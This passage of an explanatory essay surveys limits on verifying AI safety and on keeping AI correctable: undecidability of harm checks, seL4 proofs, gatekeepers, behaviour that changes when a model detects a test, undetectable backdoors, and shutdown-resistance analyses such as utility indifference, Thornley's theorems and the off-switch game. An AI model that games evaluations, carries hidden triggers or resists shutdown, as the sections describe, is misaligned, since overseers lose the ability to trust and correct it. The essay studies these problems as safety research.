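| Orthogonal vectors take about $n^2$ steps | Open, without support from SETH |
| Accurate attention takes about $n^2$ steps if its vectors get longer as the text does | Open; true if the orthogonal vectors claim is |
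| Matrix multiplication by arithmetic circuits has an exponent of at least 2.25 | Proved |
| P and NP differ | Open |

The condition in the row on attention matters because the speedup shrinks as the vectors get longer. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* gives an algorithm that beats quadratic time whenever the vectors have a fixed number of entries, $d$. The exponent on the number of tokens is about 1 when $d$ is 2 or 3, and 4/3 when it is 4 or 5. For a million tokens, an exponent of 4/3 means about $10^8$ steps instead of $10^{12}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. But the vectors in large language models often have 128 entries, which raises the exponent to about 1.97. That would save only about a third of the steps, and the ignored factors would probably add far more steps than that.

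Even with a quadratic limit on attention, models could still process long documents, but a document ten times as long would take about a hundred times as much computation. Engineers can also accept an approximation or use a different design, two of the ways Gwern listed to get around computational hardness.

Theorists already have a replacement for ETH, the weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, it rules out algorithms that take time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, such as $2^{n^{0.99}}$. The new algorithms don't refute it, because their exponent never falls below $n^{0.99}$ for large $n$. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* proves that many of the old bounds survive under this hypothesis in a slightly weaker form. For example, for finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a planar graph (a round trip through every point of a network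 drawn without crossing lines), ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out exponents such as $n^{0.49}$.

The new bounds depend on the new conjecture. Gasarch suggested replacing the 3SUM conjecture with the claim that nobody can do better than $n^{1.5}$, and joked in the Computational Complexity post that this would last until an AI found an algorithm with an exponent of 1.499999.

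### P versus NP

The new, faster algorithms for 3-SAT are far from a way to solve every hard problem quickly. Computational Complexity pointed out that they don't improve on the best exact algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which still take about $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities. Translating such a problem into 3-SAT creates so many extra variables that it cancels the gain. Subexponential algorithms for everything in NP would require a much faster method for 3-SAT.

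Gasarch thinks there is better evidence that P and NP differ than there was for the conjectures that were disproved. If SAT had a polynomial-time algorithm, so would every other problem in NP, and people have tried to solve thousands of these problems quickly for their own reasons. He wrote that no comparable theorem supported the conjectures about 3SUM, shortest paths or ETH. The evidence that P and NP differ still consists of failed attempts, but these are far more numerous and varied.

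The AI results of 2026 have not settled the question. Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October brought an answer any closer. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) calls this a "warmup" that theorists had hoped to complete since the late 1970s. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from an $n \times n$ grid of numbers. Arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can compute the determinant, but the proofs show that circuits for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in $n$. This lower bound still grows far more slowly than the roughly $2^n$ operations that the best known method uses.

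A proof that P and NP differ would be a worst-case result about every ordinary computer. It wouldn't give people an advantage over AI unless brains can quickly solve problems that computers can only solve slowly. People use shortcuts to plan delivery routes and design chips without fast exact algorithms for the general problems, and an AI could use the same shortcuts.

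## Can anyone verify that an AI is safe?

Checking one answer can be much easier than finding it, but to be sure that a program is safe, someone has to know what it will do on every input, however long it runs. No procedure can work this out for every program. This limit does not settle whether people can work it out for a particular AI, or how often the unanswerable cases come up.

### From halting to harm

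The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the most general theorem of this kind in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning what the program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, the property is undecidable, which means that no procedure can determine for every program whether the program has it. One example is whether a program ever outputs the letter X. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which are often easy to check.

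Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, which takes any program and input and reports, correctly and in finite time, whether running the program on that input would harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
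2. Do something that harms people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T stops, so it is harmful exactly when T stops on I. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. The proof of Rice's theorem is much the same, with some other behaviour in place of the harmful one.

To extend the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and has at least one way to harm people. They conclude that no algorithm can decide, in every situation, whether to let the machine act. These assumptions are too weak to support that conclusion. A program that runs any code in isolation and then prints "done" is harmless, even if its language contains a harmful instruction that it never uses. The question is undecidable only if the machine's harmful acts can depend on how an arbitrary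 computation turns out. That may well be true of a machine that acts on its own conclusions, but the ability to run any program doesn't guarantee it.

Yampolskiy, who thinks containment will fail, also notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) raises the narrower objection that Rice's theorem may not settle whether a machine is contained, because containment may depend on how the machine computes as well as on what it outputs. The paper still gives reasons to expect that containment is undecidable, and the objection doesn't affect the two-step program, which links harm directly to halting.

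Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people could, at best, make a harm checker's error rate as small as they liked but never zero. Most safety engineering aims for no more than that, though Yampolskiy demands more. Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence.

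One of their own examples shows that people can solve part of an undecidable problem. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that, before stopping, writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof.

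### A safe that opens if Goldbach was wrong

Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 is 3 + 5 and 10 is 3 + 7. Nobody has proved it, but no exception exists below $4 \times 10^{18}$. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses it to write a short program whose safety is an open problem:

- For n = 4, 6, 8 and so on, check whether n is the sum of two primes. If it isn't, open the safe.

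Opening the safe stands for any forbidden act. The program will eventually open the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and otherwise it will search forever without doing anything wrong. Anyone who certified that the program is safe would therefore have proved the conjecture.

Testing can't show that the program is safe, because it detects only violations that occur during the test. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, enough to check every even number up to 2,000,004, and it passed every time. A similar program based on the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

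A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle whether this program ever opens the safe, but a programmer could write another program around a different open problem. In practice, though, a gatekeeper doesn't need to know whether the conjecture is true. It can refuse any program that contains an instruction to open the safe, or run the search without giving it access to the safe.

### Programs built to be checked

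A theorem about all programs doesn't rule out proofs about programs designed to be checkable. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from a few components with a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This method could produce infinitely many systems, each with a proof, even though no procedure can sort every possible system into safe and unsafe.

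They care most about halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, for each input, so it always stops. If the input has $L$ bits, a checker could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs and pass each output to a "judge", a program that reports whether the output is acceptable. This makes the question decidable, but the check is hardly practical, since even a 20-character message takes up 160 bits, which allows more than $10^{48}$ different messages.

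A filter takes less work. It runs the judge on each output as the network produces it and replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed, approved one. The combined system then satisfies the judge whatever the network does. But Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. In one of their examples, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a filter forces the estimate to lie between 0 and 1. The filter guarantees a valid probability, but the network may still be unable to recognize a cat.

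Agents create a further problem because they call a model repeatedly and might never stop, in which case the judge would never receive a final result. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system to finish within around $2^{80}$ steps, which would take two weeks on a computer performing $10^{18}$ operations a second. The fact that every real computer is finite does not provide a practical limit, because a computer with only a million bits of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states. Even with a counter, a judge that looks at one output at a time could approve a series of actions that are harmful only in combination.

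### What the seL4 proof covers

The best evidence that people can verify serious software is the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *seL4* that it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that the C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. They later proved that the kernel stops applications from changing data without permission.

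The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from its specification. During that time, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including its startup code. The contrast suggests that the proof made a difference.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed verification of restricted programs as useless for superintelligence, partly because a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language. But seL4 is written in C, which is a general-purpose language, and its developers needed a proof only for the program they wrote, not a method that works for every C program. The kernel also protects data from applications that nobody has verified. An application can contain the Goldbach search, and if it has no permission to open the safe, the kernel will block the attempt whether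 or not the conjecture is true.

Every such proof has assumptions. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, seL4's proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works properly, and that devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory would invalidate the guarantee. The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes. Engineers can shorten this list, but some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

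The larger gap is between meeting a specification and avoiding harm. The seL4 project warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The kernel's specification covers memory and permissions, which have exact definitions. An application with permission to send email can send a fraudulent one without violating the specification. Nobody has a similarly exact definition of harm, which depends on what people do with an AI's output and what happens to them afterwards.

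Another difficulty is that nobody specifies what each parameter in a trained network is for. Training sets the parameters, often billions of them, whereas the seL4 developers designed their code with the proof in mind. Engineers could prove that a chip multiplies the network's matrices correctly, but that proof would not rule out dangerous behaviour by the network itself. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), one common type of automated prover stalls on networks with billions of parameters.

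### What finite evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle's November 2026 paper is about an already common setup in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides whether each one may run. The gatekeeper reads each program and has two rulebooks, one for programs it may allow and one for programs it must refuse. Every entry needs a certificate, meaning evidence a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle asked whether both rulebooks could be complete for three simple requirements.

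| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe at step 500, the number 500 is a certificate that the program is unsafe, because anyone can run it for 500 steps and check. But no amount of watching can certify that a program is safe, because a program that hasn't opened the safe yet may open it at the next step. Some safe programs do have certificates, such as those with no instruction that opens the safe. The theorem is that no rulebook can cover all the safe programs without including some unsafe ones.

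Some violations of secrecy are also impossible to confirm. Suppose a program publishes a number when the secret is 0 and has published nothing yet when the secret is 1. It may be leaking the secret, or it may just be slow. We also can't confirm by watching a program whether it meets the requirement to answer every request. A program that has answered a thousand requests might ignore the next one, and a program that hasn't answered yet might still do so.

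Pérez-Acle proved that, for requirements about visible behaviour, certificates can cover a whole category of programs only if a finite record of events can show that a program belongs to it, whatever the program does later. The paper therefore recommends requiring something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Such a rule is easier to certify, but a program could publish the statement and then do harm.

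Every correct rulebook also fails to certify some safe program that is not much longer than the rulebook's own checking code. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't contain such a certificate, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker.

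### A deadline helps, at a price

If programs may run only for an hour, the question becomes decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for an hour and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker that is always right can do much better than this in the worst case.

The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program opens the safe if the checker reports "safe" and does nothing if it reports "unsafe". A checker that reports well before the one-hour deadline is therefore wrong about this program, but one that takes the whole hour can be right, because the program then has no time left to act.

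In a simulation, Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right at all eight limits. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction.

Checking a program can be impractical even if its memory is finite. A program with only 300 bits of memory can be in $2^{300}$ states, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and a checker that is always right needs roughly that many steps in the worst case.

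The practical lesson is to use a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs the program and blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it. In the worst case this takes about as long as checking the program in advance. But a sandbox can block only what it can detect at the time, such as an attempt to open a file. It can't easily detect that a paragraph of medical advice will hurt someone.

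### A partial list

A gatekeeper must allow certain programs and refuse certain others, but it doesn't have to classify every program. It can refuse safe programs that it isn't obliged to allow. Pérez-Acle proved that a gatekeeper can always reach a correct verdict in this looser sense exactly when there is a list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, and a procedure can determine whether any given program is on that list.

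Engineers already use systems that accept only programs proved safe. Linux lets users add small programs to its core through a system called eBPF, whose verifier rejects any program it can't prove safe. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, which the recipient checks.

The drawback is that the gatekeeper also rejects safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on tiny machines for which the right answer is always known, using a crude rule that admits only machines with no forbidden operation. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five.

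Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reached a similar limit for very capable AI in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. No algorithm can certify that such an AI behaves safely and be infallible, complete and tractable all at once, even on finite hardware. A partial list of programs certified as safe gives up completeness to keep the other two properties. How much that loss matters depends on whether the list includes the useful programs.

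### How often the obstacle appears

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within a few steps. Watching for 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For the longest programs, watching for 16 steps reduced the share missed to 2.9%, and 32 steps reduced it to 0.2%. Across all lengths, watching for 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and watching for 128 or more missed none.

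The test for leaked secrets wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length, however long it ran beyond 64 steps. In the longest tests, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was always ahead when the test ended.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This fits the programs in the experiment, but a capable AI doesn't write instructions at random, and the paper doesn't claim to estimate how often real agents would cause trouble. An AI could beat a short test without a self-referential program, by writing one that counts to a billion and then opens the safe. A gatekeeper that admits only programs on a sound list would refuse that program, so the list is a better defence than a longer test against an AI that may be trying to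 get past it.

### When behaviour can't tell two systems apart

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read the whole program, so the difficulty is "computational, not informational". People who test a chatbot by sending it prompts may instead lack the information they need, and a faster computer won't supply it.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this with three assumptions:

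- Testers see how a system behaves in only finitely many situations.
- A system can respond to cues that reveal whether it is in a test.
- Two possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

The testers then can't tell which of the two they have. This follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so the proof adds little. The important question is whether real training produces pairs of systems like that.

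A simulation in the paper shows how large the hidden difference could be. An agent has to cross a grid while avoiding lava. Guardrails always mark the safe path in the tests, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another is careful when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

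Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced ordinary use. With the original wording, it gave the right label every time, even for new prompts. With reworded instructions, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases. The training rewarded this switch, so the experiment shows that such models are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. The failures suggest that the model had learned to respond to particular words, not to the idea of being tested.

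More tests of the same kind don't solve the problem, but more realistic ones can help. Let $I$ be the information, in bits, that the system's observations give about whether it is in a test, when tests and ordinary use are equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any given behaviour can differ between the two by at most

$$\sqrt{2I}.$$

If the cues carry 0.005 bits, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a thousand, testers would have to reduce $I$ to 0.0000005 bits. Realistic tests can therefore rule out large differences, but they would have to be almost perfect to rule out a rare catastrophe this way.

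Looking inside the system could provide the missing information. Two systems that give the same answers may compute them differently, and an inspector who records their internal activity might notice the difference. In the grid example, the inspector could find that one agent counts the guardrails and chooses its route accordingly. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that existing tools can do this reliably for language models.

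Someone with a complete copy of a model and the software around it has, in principle, all the information that determines what it will do with each input, apart from any random choices. The difficulty is again computational, because the inspector has to extract the relevant facts from billions of numbers.

### Removing flaws that nobody can find

Verifying that an AI is safe can be infeasible if someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets a person who knows about it control the model's output. For example, a company might sell a tax authority an accurate fraud detector that secretly approves its clients' returns. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no efficient test can distinguish a model with a backdoor from one without, unless the tester can break standard cryptography. For certain simple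 kinds of model, this is true even if the tester can read every parameter. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this work to deep networks.

The 2022 result depends on a cryptographic assumption and would lose its support if that assumption turned out to be false. It also concerns flaws that a skilled adversary has hidden, so it gives no reason to think that flaws arising by accident in training are equally hard to find.

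An undetectable flaw may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing one to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The paper's methods build on work from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs.

As a simple example, suppose inputs and outputs are whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and the right answers follow the rule $f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)$. A user who wants $f(x)$ picks a random $r$, asks the model for $f(x + r)$ and $f(r)$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question, taken alone, is random, so a flaw planted at $x$ is unlikely to matter. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, no matter which 1%, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. If the user does this three times and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error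 is at most about 0.1%.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that related methods work when the right answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain other simple functions such as shallow decision trees. The methods assume nothing about the model that the user can't check directly, but the right answers must have a known structure. Nobody knows of one for requests such as "write a business plan", so the methods don't yet apply to chatbots in general. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

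How a flaw got into the model also affects whether a defender can find it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If they can teach the model when to misbehave, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. Cryptography therefore can't protect this kind of backdoor. The defender still has to obtain examples that set off the bad behaviour, which may be difficult if they are rare. The result also doesn't cover attackers who control other parts of training or edit the parameters directly. A company that trains its own model on other people's data is therefore in a better position than one that buys a finished model from a developer it doesn't trust.

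## Can a capable AI stay open to correction?

If nobody can be sure in advance that an AI is safe, people will want to be able to stop it or change it later. An engineer can stop an ordinary faulty program whatever its purpose, but may not be able to stop an AI that can plan ahead, knows about its off switch and can interfere with it. Yampolskiy treats control of such a machine as impossible. Other researchers have tried to work out exactly which agents would resist correction, and their proofs depend on premises that a designer might be able to avoid.

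### Why an agent might resist

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death, because shutdown would stop it from pursuing that goal. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A similar argument applies to changing an agent's goal. An agent that maximizes paperclips would expect fewer paperclips if engineers gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to stop them, even if it knows they never meant to build a paperclip maximizer.

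*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) tries to show how common such goals are. It considers a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation and assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For example, the agent might be able to shut down or to keep returning to any of nine other states. For each goal that favours shutting down, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of these nine states gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, these new goals all favour staying on, so at least 90% of the possible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

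In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. He points out that a person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake either. Modern AI systems also carry lessons over to new cases. This objection removes the basis for the 90% figure, but experiments are needed to find out how well lessons about shutdown carry over.

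Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to a single shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, a score that the agent tries to make as high as possible, that would lead it to meet five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause someone else to.
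4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A shutdown button is a crude form of correction, but Carey and Everitt argue in *Human Control* (2023) that solving shutdown is probably key to solving correction in general, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further changes.

Soares and colleagues argued that a penalty for tampering isn't enough, because the agent would still benefit from finding a form of tampering that the penalty didn't cover. They compared adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted an agent with no reason to tamper.

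### Paying an agent to be indifferent

Suppose an agent expects to earn 100 points if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance someone will press the shutdown button. If shutting down earns nothing, the agent expects 50 points. If it spends 1 point to block the button, it expects 99. If shutting down earns 200 points, the agent does better by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

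Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making the agent indifferent between the two outcomes. He imagined a person watching an AI with a finger on a detonator, which is little protection if the AI can take control of the detonator or the person. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, an agent that shuts down receives compensation for the points it would otherwise have expected to earn. If $a$ is the agent's first action, $U_N$ its score for normal work and $U_S$ its score for shutting down, the compensation is

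$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a].$$

The agent's total score is $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + f(a)$ if someone does. Either way, it expects $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a]$, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press. In the example, it expects 100 points whether or not someone presses the button, and blocking the button would lower that to 99. Once someone has pressed the button, $f(a)$ is fixed, and the agent can raise its score only by shutting down properly.

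This satisfies the first requirement and, on a natural reading, the fifth, but Soares and colleagues found two serious failures. Suppose the agent writes software for cranes on a building site. Making the cranes stop when someone presses the button would take a little time, and the agent would not spend even that, because the compensation would make up for the lower $U_S$ if the cranes kept moving after a press. The agent therefore violates the fourth requirement.

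The agent also has a reason to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will earn it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the compensation raises the score after tails to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement. It would also have a reason to dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads, which violates the second.

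Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem, but that the crane problem was harder. A version of Armstrong's method avoids the crane problem but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Even defining "shut down" is difficult, because a crane that stops at once might endanger people nearby. These are failures of particular designs, and Soares and colleagues did not prove that every design must fail.

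### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved more general results about agents' preferences. To say that an agent prefers something here means only that it would reliably choose it. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Thornley's first theorem is that it will try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and try to cause one if it prefers to shut down. The theorem has six premises:

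- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about the results.
- Moving probability between options that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
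- It prefers a higher chance of getting the better of two options.

An agent with no preference about shutdown would avoid this conclusion. But Thornley's second theorem shows that this lack of preference is fragile if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. If two options are ranked equal, a slight improvement to one makes the agent prefer it.

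Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover zero to five facts in either. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Each short run can rank equal to at most one long run, so the agent has no preference in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one, which can give it a reason to tamper with the button.

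Tampering usually uses up time or energy, which might deter an agent. Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes tamper anyway. Suppose that the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that one more day with no discoveries makes no difference to it. It would then give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. A less patient agent would give up less to avoid shutdown, but it would also be less useful for long projects.

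Thornley doesn't conclude that the problem is unsolvable. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one premise, so the theorems show designers which premises they might give up. The premise about tampering is an obvious one to drop, since developers could train an agent to dislike tampering. But Thornley warns that the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or that a big enough opportunity might outweigh its dislike.

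Thorstad objects that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. An order to stop can also change an agent's choice, because it is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and because an agent that cares about people's wishes may not want to disobey. So an AI could be far from perfectly aligned and still stop after an urgent warning.

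This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a forecast of catastrophe. But it depends on the agent caring enough about what people want, and people most need an off switch when the agent doesn't.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's own proposal is to drop complete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates incomplete preferences with ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they ranked pistachio exactly equal to plain mint, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

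He suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters before it shuts down. He calls this condition POST. A paperclip-maximizing agent that satisfied POST would prefer more paperclips to fewer in a run of a given length, but would choose at random between a short run and a long one, however many more paperclips the long one produced. Together with some other conditions, POST implies that the agent never gives anything up to change how long it is likely to run.

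Suppose an AI is drafting a speech for a mayor. It can leave its shutdown time alone or spend effort trying to delay it.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Try to delay it | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximizes its expected score will try to delay shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time before shutdown, and compares its options' scores separately for each length. Leaving the shutdown time alone scores better in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone.

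In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents this way to collect coins on a grid with a button that delays shutdown. The agents got less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and they couldn't remember their earlier choices, so their best strategy was to choose lengths at random. On new grids, they chose lengths fairly randomly and collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did.

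A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test questions were like the one about the speech and differed from those in training. The average probability of paying to delay shutdown fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of questions on which paying was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

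These results are encouraging, but they come from multiple-choice questions, and an agent that gave something up to delay its shutdown a quarter of the time would not be safe. Llama also became reluctant to affect its shutdown time even when doing so would have improved its score for every length. To serve as a backup, POST would have to be easier to train reliably than alignment, and Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether it is.

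Thorstad's main objection to POST is that it makes agents give up reward. Suppose a short run can earn a coin worth 2 and a long run one worth 4. An agent that chooses each length half the time earns 3 on average instead of 4. If the second coin were worth 100, it would earn 51 instead of 100. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares an agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose. Thornley replies that in the real world, where no action guarantees the length of a run, such an agent would behave like a person who is sure they can't affect when they will die. That person could still work well, but might not look before crossing the road.

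Another worry is that someone could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. If the ice cream eater trades mint with chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, they end up with a flavor they like less than the one they started with. An agent that noticed this danger might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can make a plan and stick to it, for instance by refusing any trade that would leave it worse off than it began. Some philosophers call this irrational, but that doesn't matter to an engineer if the agent can do it.

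### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but which is uncertain what those preferences are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the human, who can let it act or switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

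$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$$

on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows the true value would allow the action only if it was good, so deferring to that human is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $q$, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-q) \times 10 - 0.4q \times 20 = 6 - 14q.$$

This is positive as long as $q$ is below $6/14$, or about 0.43, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working even if the human is wrong two times in five.

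That reason disappears if the robot is certain. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth $10 - 10q$, which is lower if the human ever errs. Near-certainty is enough to remove it if the human is unreliable. With a human who errs 10% of the time, a robot that is 90% sure the action is good expects 7.9 from deferring and 7 from acting. At 95%, it expects 8.45 from deferring and 8.5 from acting, so it would rather bypass the human, even though its confidence may be mistaken.

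Later work confirms that deference depends on these conditions. Wängberg and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), modelled human mistakes as random and found that whether the robot defers depends on how confident it is in itself and in the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

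The human's decision also has to be the robot's best source of information. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. In the example, a robot that could predict the right decision from old emails with a 5% error rate would expect 5.3, compared with 4.6 from deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot that knows things the human doesn't may avoid shutdown even if it shares the human's goals, because the human might switch it off by mistake.

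The philosopher Sven Neth raised two further problems in 2025. First, the robot might not value learning. An agent that maximizes expected value never loses by getting free information, but agents that follow some other decision rules can prefer not to get it. Second, a robot that does value learning might not be certain that the human's decision would reveal what people want.

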